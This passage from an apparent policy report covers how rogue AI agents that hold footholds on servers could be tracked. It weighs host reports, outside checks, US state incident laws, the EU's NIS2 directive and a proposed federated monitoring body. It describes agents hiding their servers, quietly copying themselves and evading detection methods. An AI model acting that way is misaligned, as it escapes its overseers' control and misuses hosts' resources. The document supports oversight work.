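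Rogue agents would be harder to check than phishing sites. A phishing site has to be visible to its victims, but an agent's server may refuse all connections from strangers. An outside checker couldn't tell whether such a server was running, so for many footholds the provider's report may be the only evidence.

Hosts' reports and outside checks are most useful where they cover the same footholds. Suppose hosts report closing 200 footholds in a quarter, and an outsider can check 50 of them. If five of those 50 are still running, the hosts have probably recorded some closures too early. The other 150 may have a different error rate.

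For providers that report nothing, an outsider could publish a list of the valid reports sent to them and the footholds still running a week later. The list would put pressure on the companies that supply these providers with connections and data-center space, and it would keep the footholds there in the total.

### What current law would supply

Three US states have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents, but these laws would supply very little of the shared record. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

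Under California's SB 53, a developer normally has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency services office. The report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include the time when anyone ended the agent's use of a server or account. New York allows only 72 hours. The New York and Illinois laws don't appear to require takedown times either.

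The California definition is also narrow. It covers loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, which leaves out the agents on the German wiki. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most of the footholds defenders would want to time would probably fall below both thresholds. California's emergency services office must publish annual summaries starting in 2027, but they will be anonymized and aggregated, so outsiders can't use them to link cases or work out individual times.

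All three laws apply to developers, so they don't require a hosting company, a domain registrar or a stablecoin issuer to report anything. A company that both develops models and rents out servers has duties for its models but not for an agent that a customer runs on its machines.

The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires cloud companies, data centers and domain registries to report significant incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. But it covers incidents that seriously disrupt a company's services or harm others, and an agent that pays its bills and quietly copies itself might do neither until much later.

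Lawmakers could make the state laws much more useful with a small amendment requiring a follow-up report that gives the times of first use, discovery and confirmed end for every outside system the agents used. OpenAI had to work out most of those times anyway for its account of the July break-in. Getting the same information from hosts and payment companies would require a separate law.

### A federated monitor

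Bollinger and colleagues propose a federated international body to watch for AI systems operating outside human control. Governments, universities, civil society groups and individual investigators would collect information separately and combine it. They compare this arrangement to disease surveillance, where many clinics report to a common system, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency's use of public information to supplement its inspections. The body would need agreed data standards and categories, which don't yet exist on any scale.

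Government AI safety institutes would connect the body to non-public information, because some of them already work with AI companies. Bollinger and colleagues estimate the cost at around $50 million for the first two to three years. They want most of it to come from philanthropic foundations, with a cap on any one funder's share and no money from the AI companies it would monitor. Those companies could still provide computing power or access to models, under agreements that gave them no influence over what the body published.

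The body's proponents acknowledge several weaknesses. It couldn't force anyone to hand over private logs or billing records. Its collection of sensitive information would attract spies and perhaps AI systems trying to avoid detection. If it published its detection methods in full, agents could learn to evade them, but if it kept them secret, fewer people could contribute. Political interest might also fade if nothing dramatic happened.

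The proposal has a further gap when it comes to measuring takedowns, because it deliberately leaves out incident response, on the grounds that a body that tried to do both monitoring and response would do neither well. But the times of the report, the action and the confirmed end come from the people who respond. Without that information, a monitor could count sightings of rogue agents but couldn't tell how long any of them lasted. It would at least need to receive closed cases from the hosts and developers that handled them.

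A few organizations could test the shared record before anyone builds such a body. A model developer, two or three hosts and a safety institute could each fill it in for the same ten invented case files and compare the results. When Wang and colleagues had AI models from two companies classify the same incidents, agreement ranged from 0.65 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If the organizations disagreed about when an agent was discovered in the same case file, they would need to rewrite their definition of discovery before using it on real servers.
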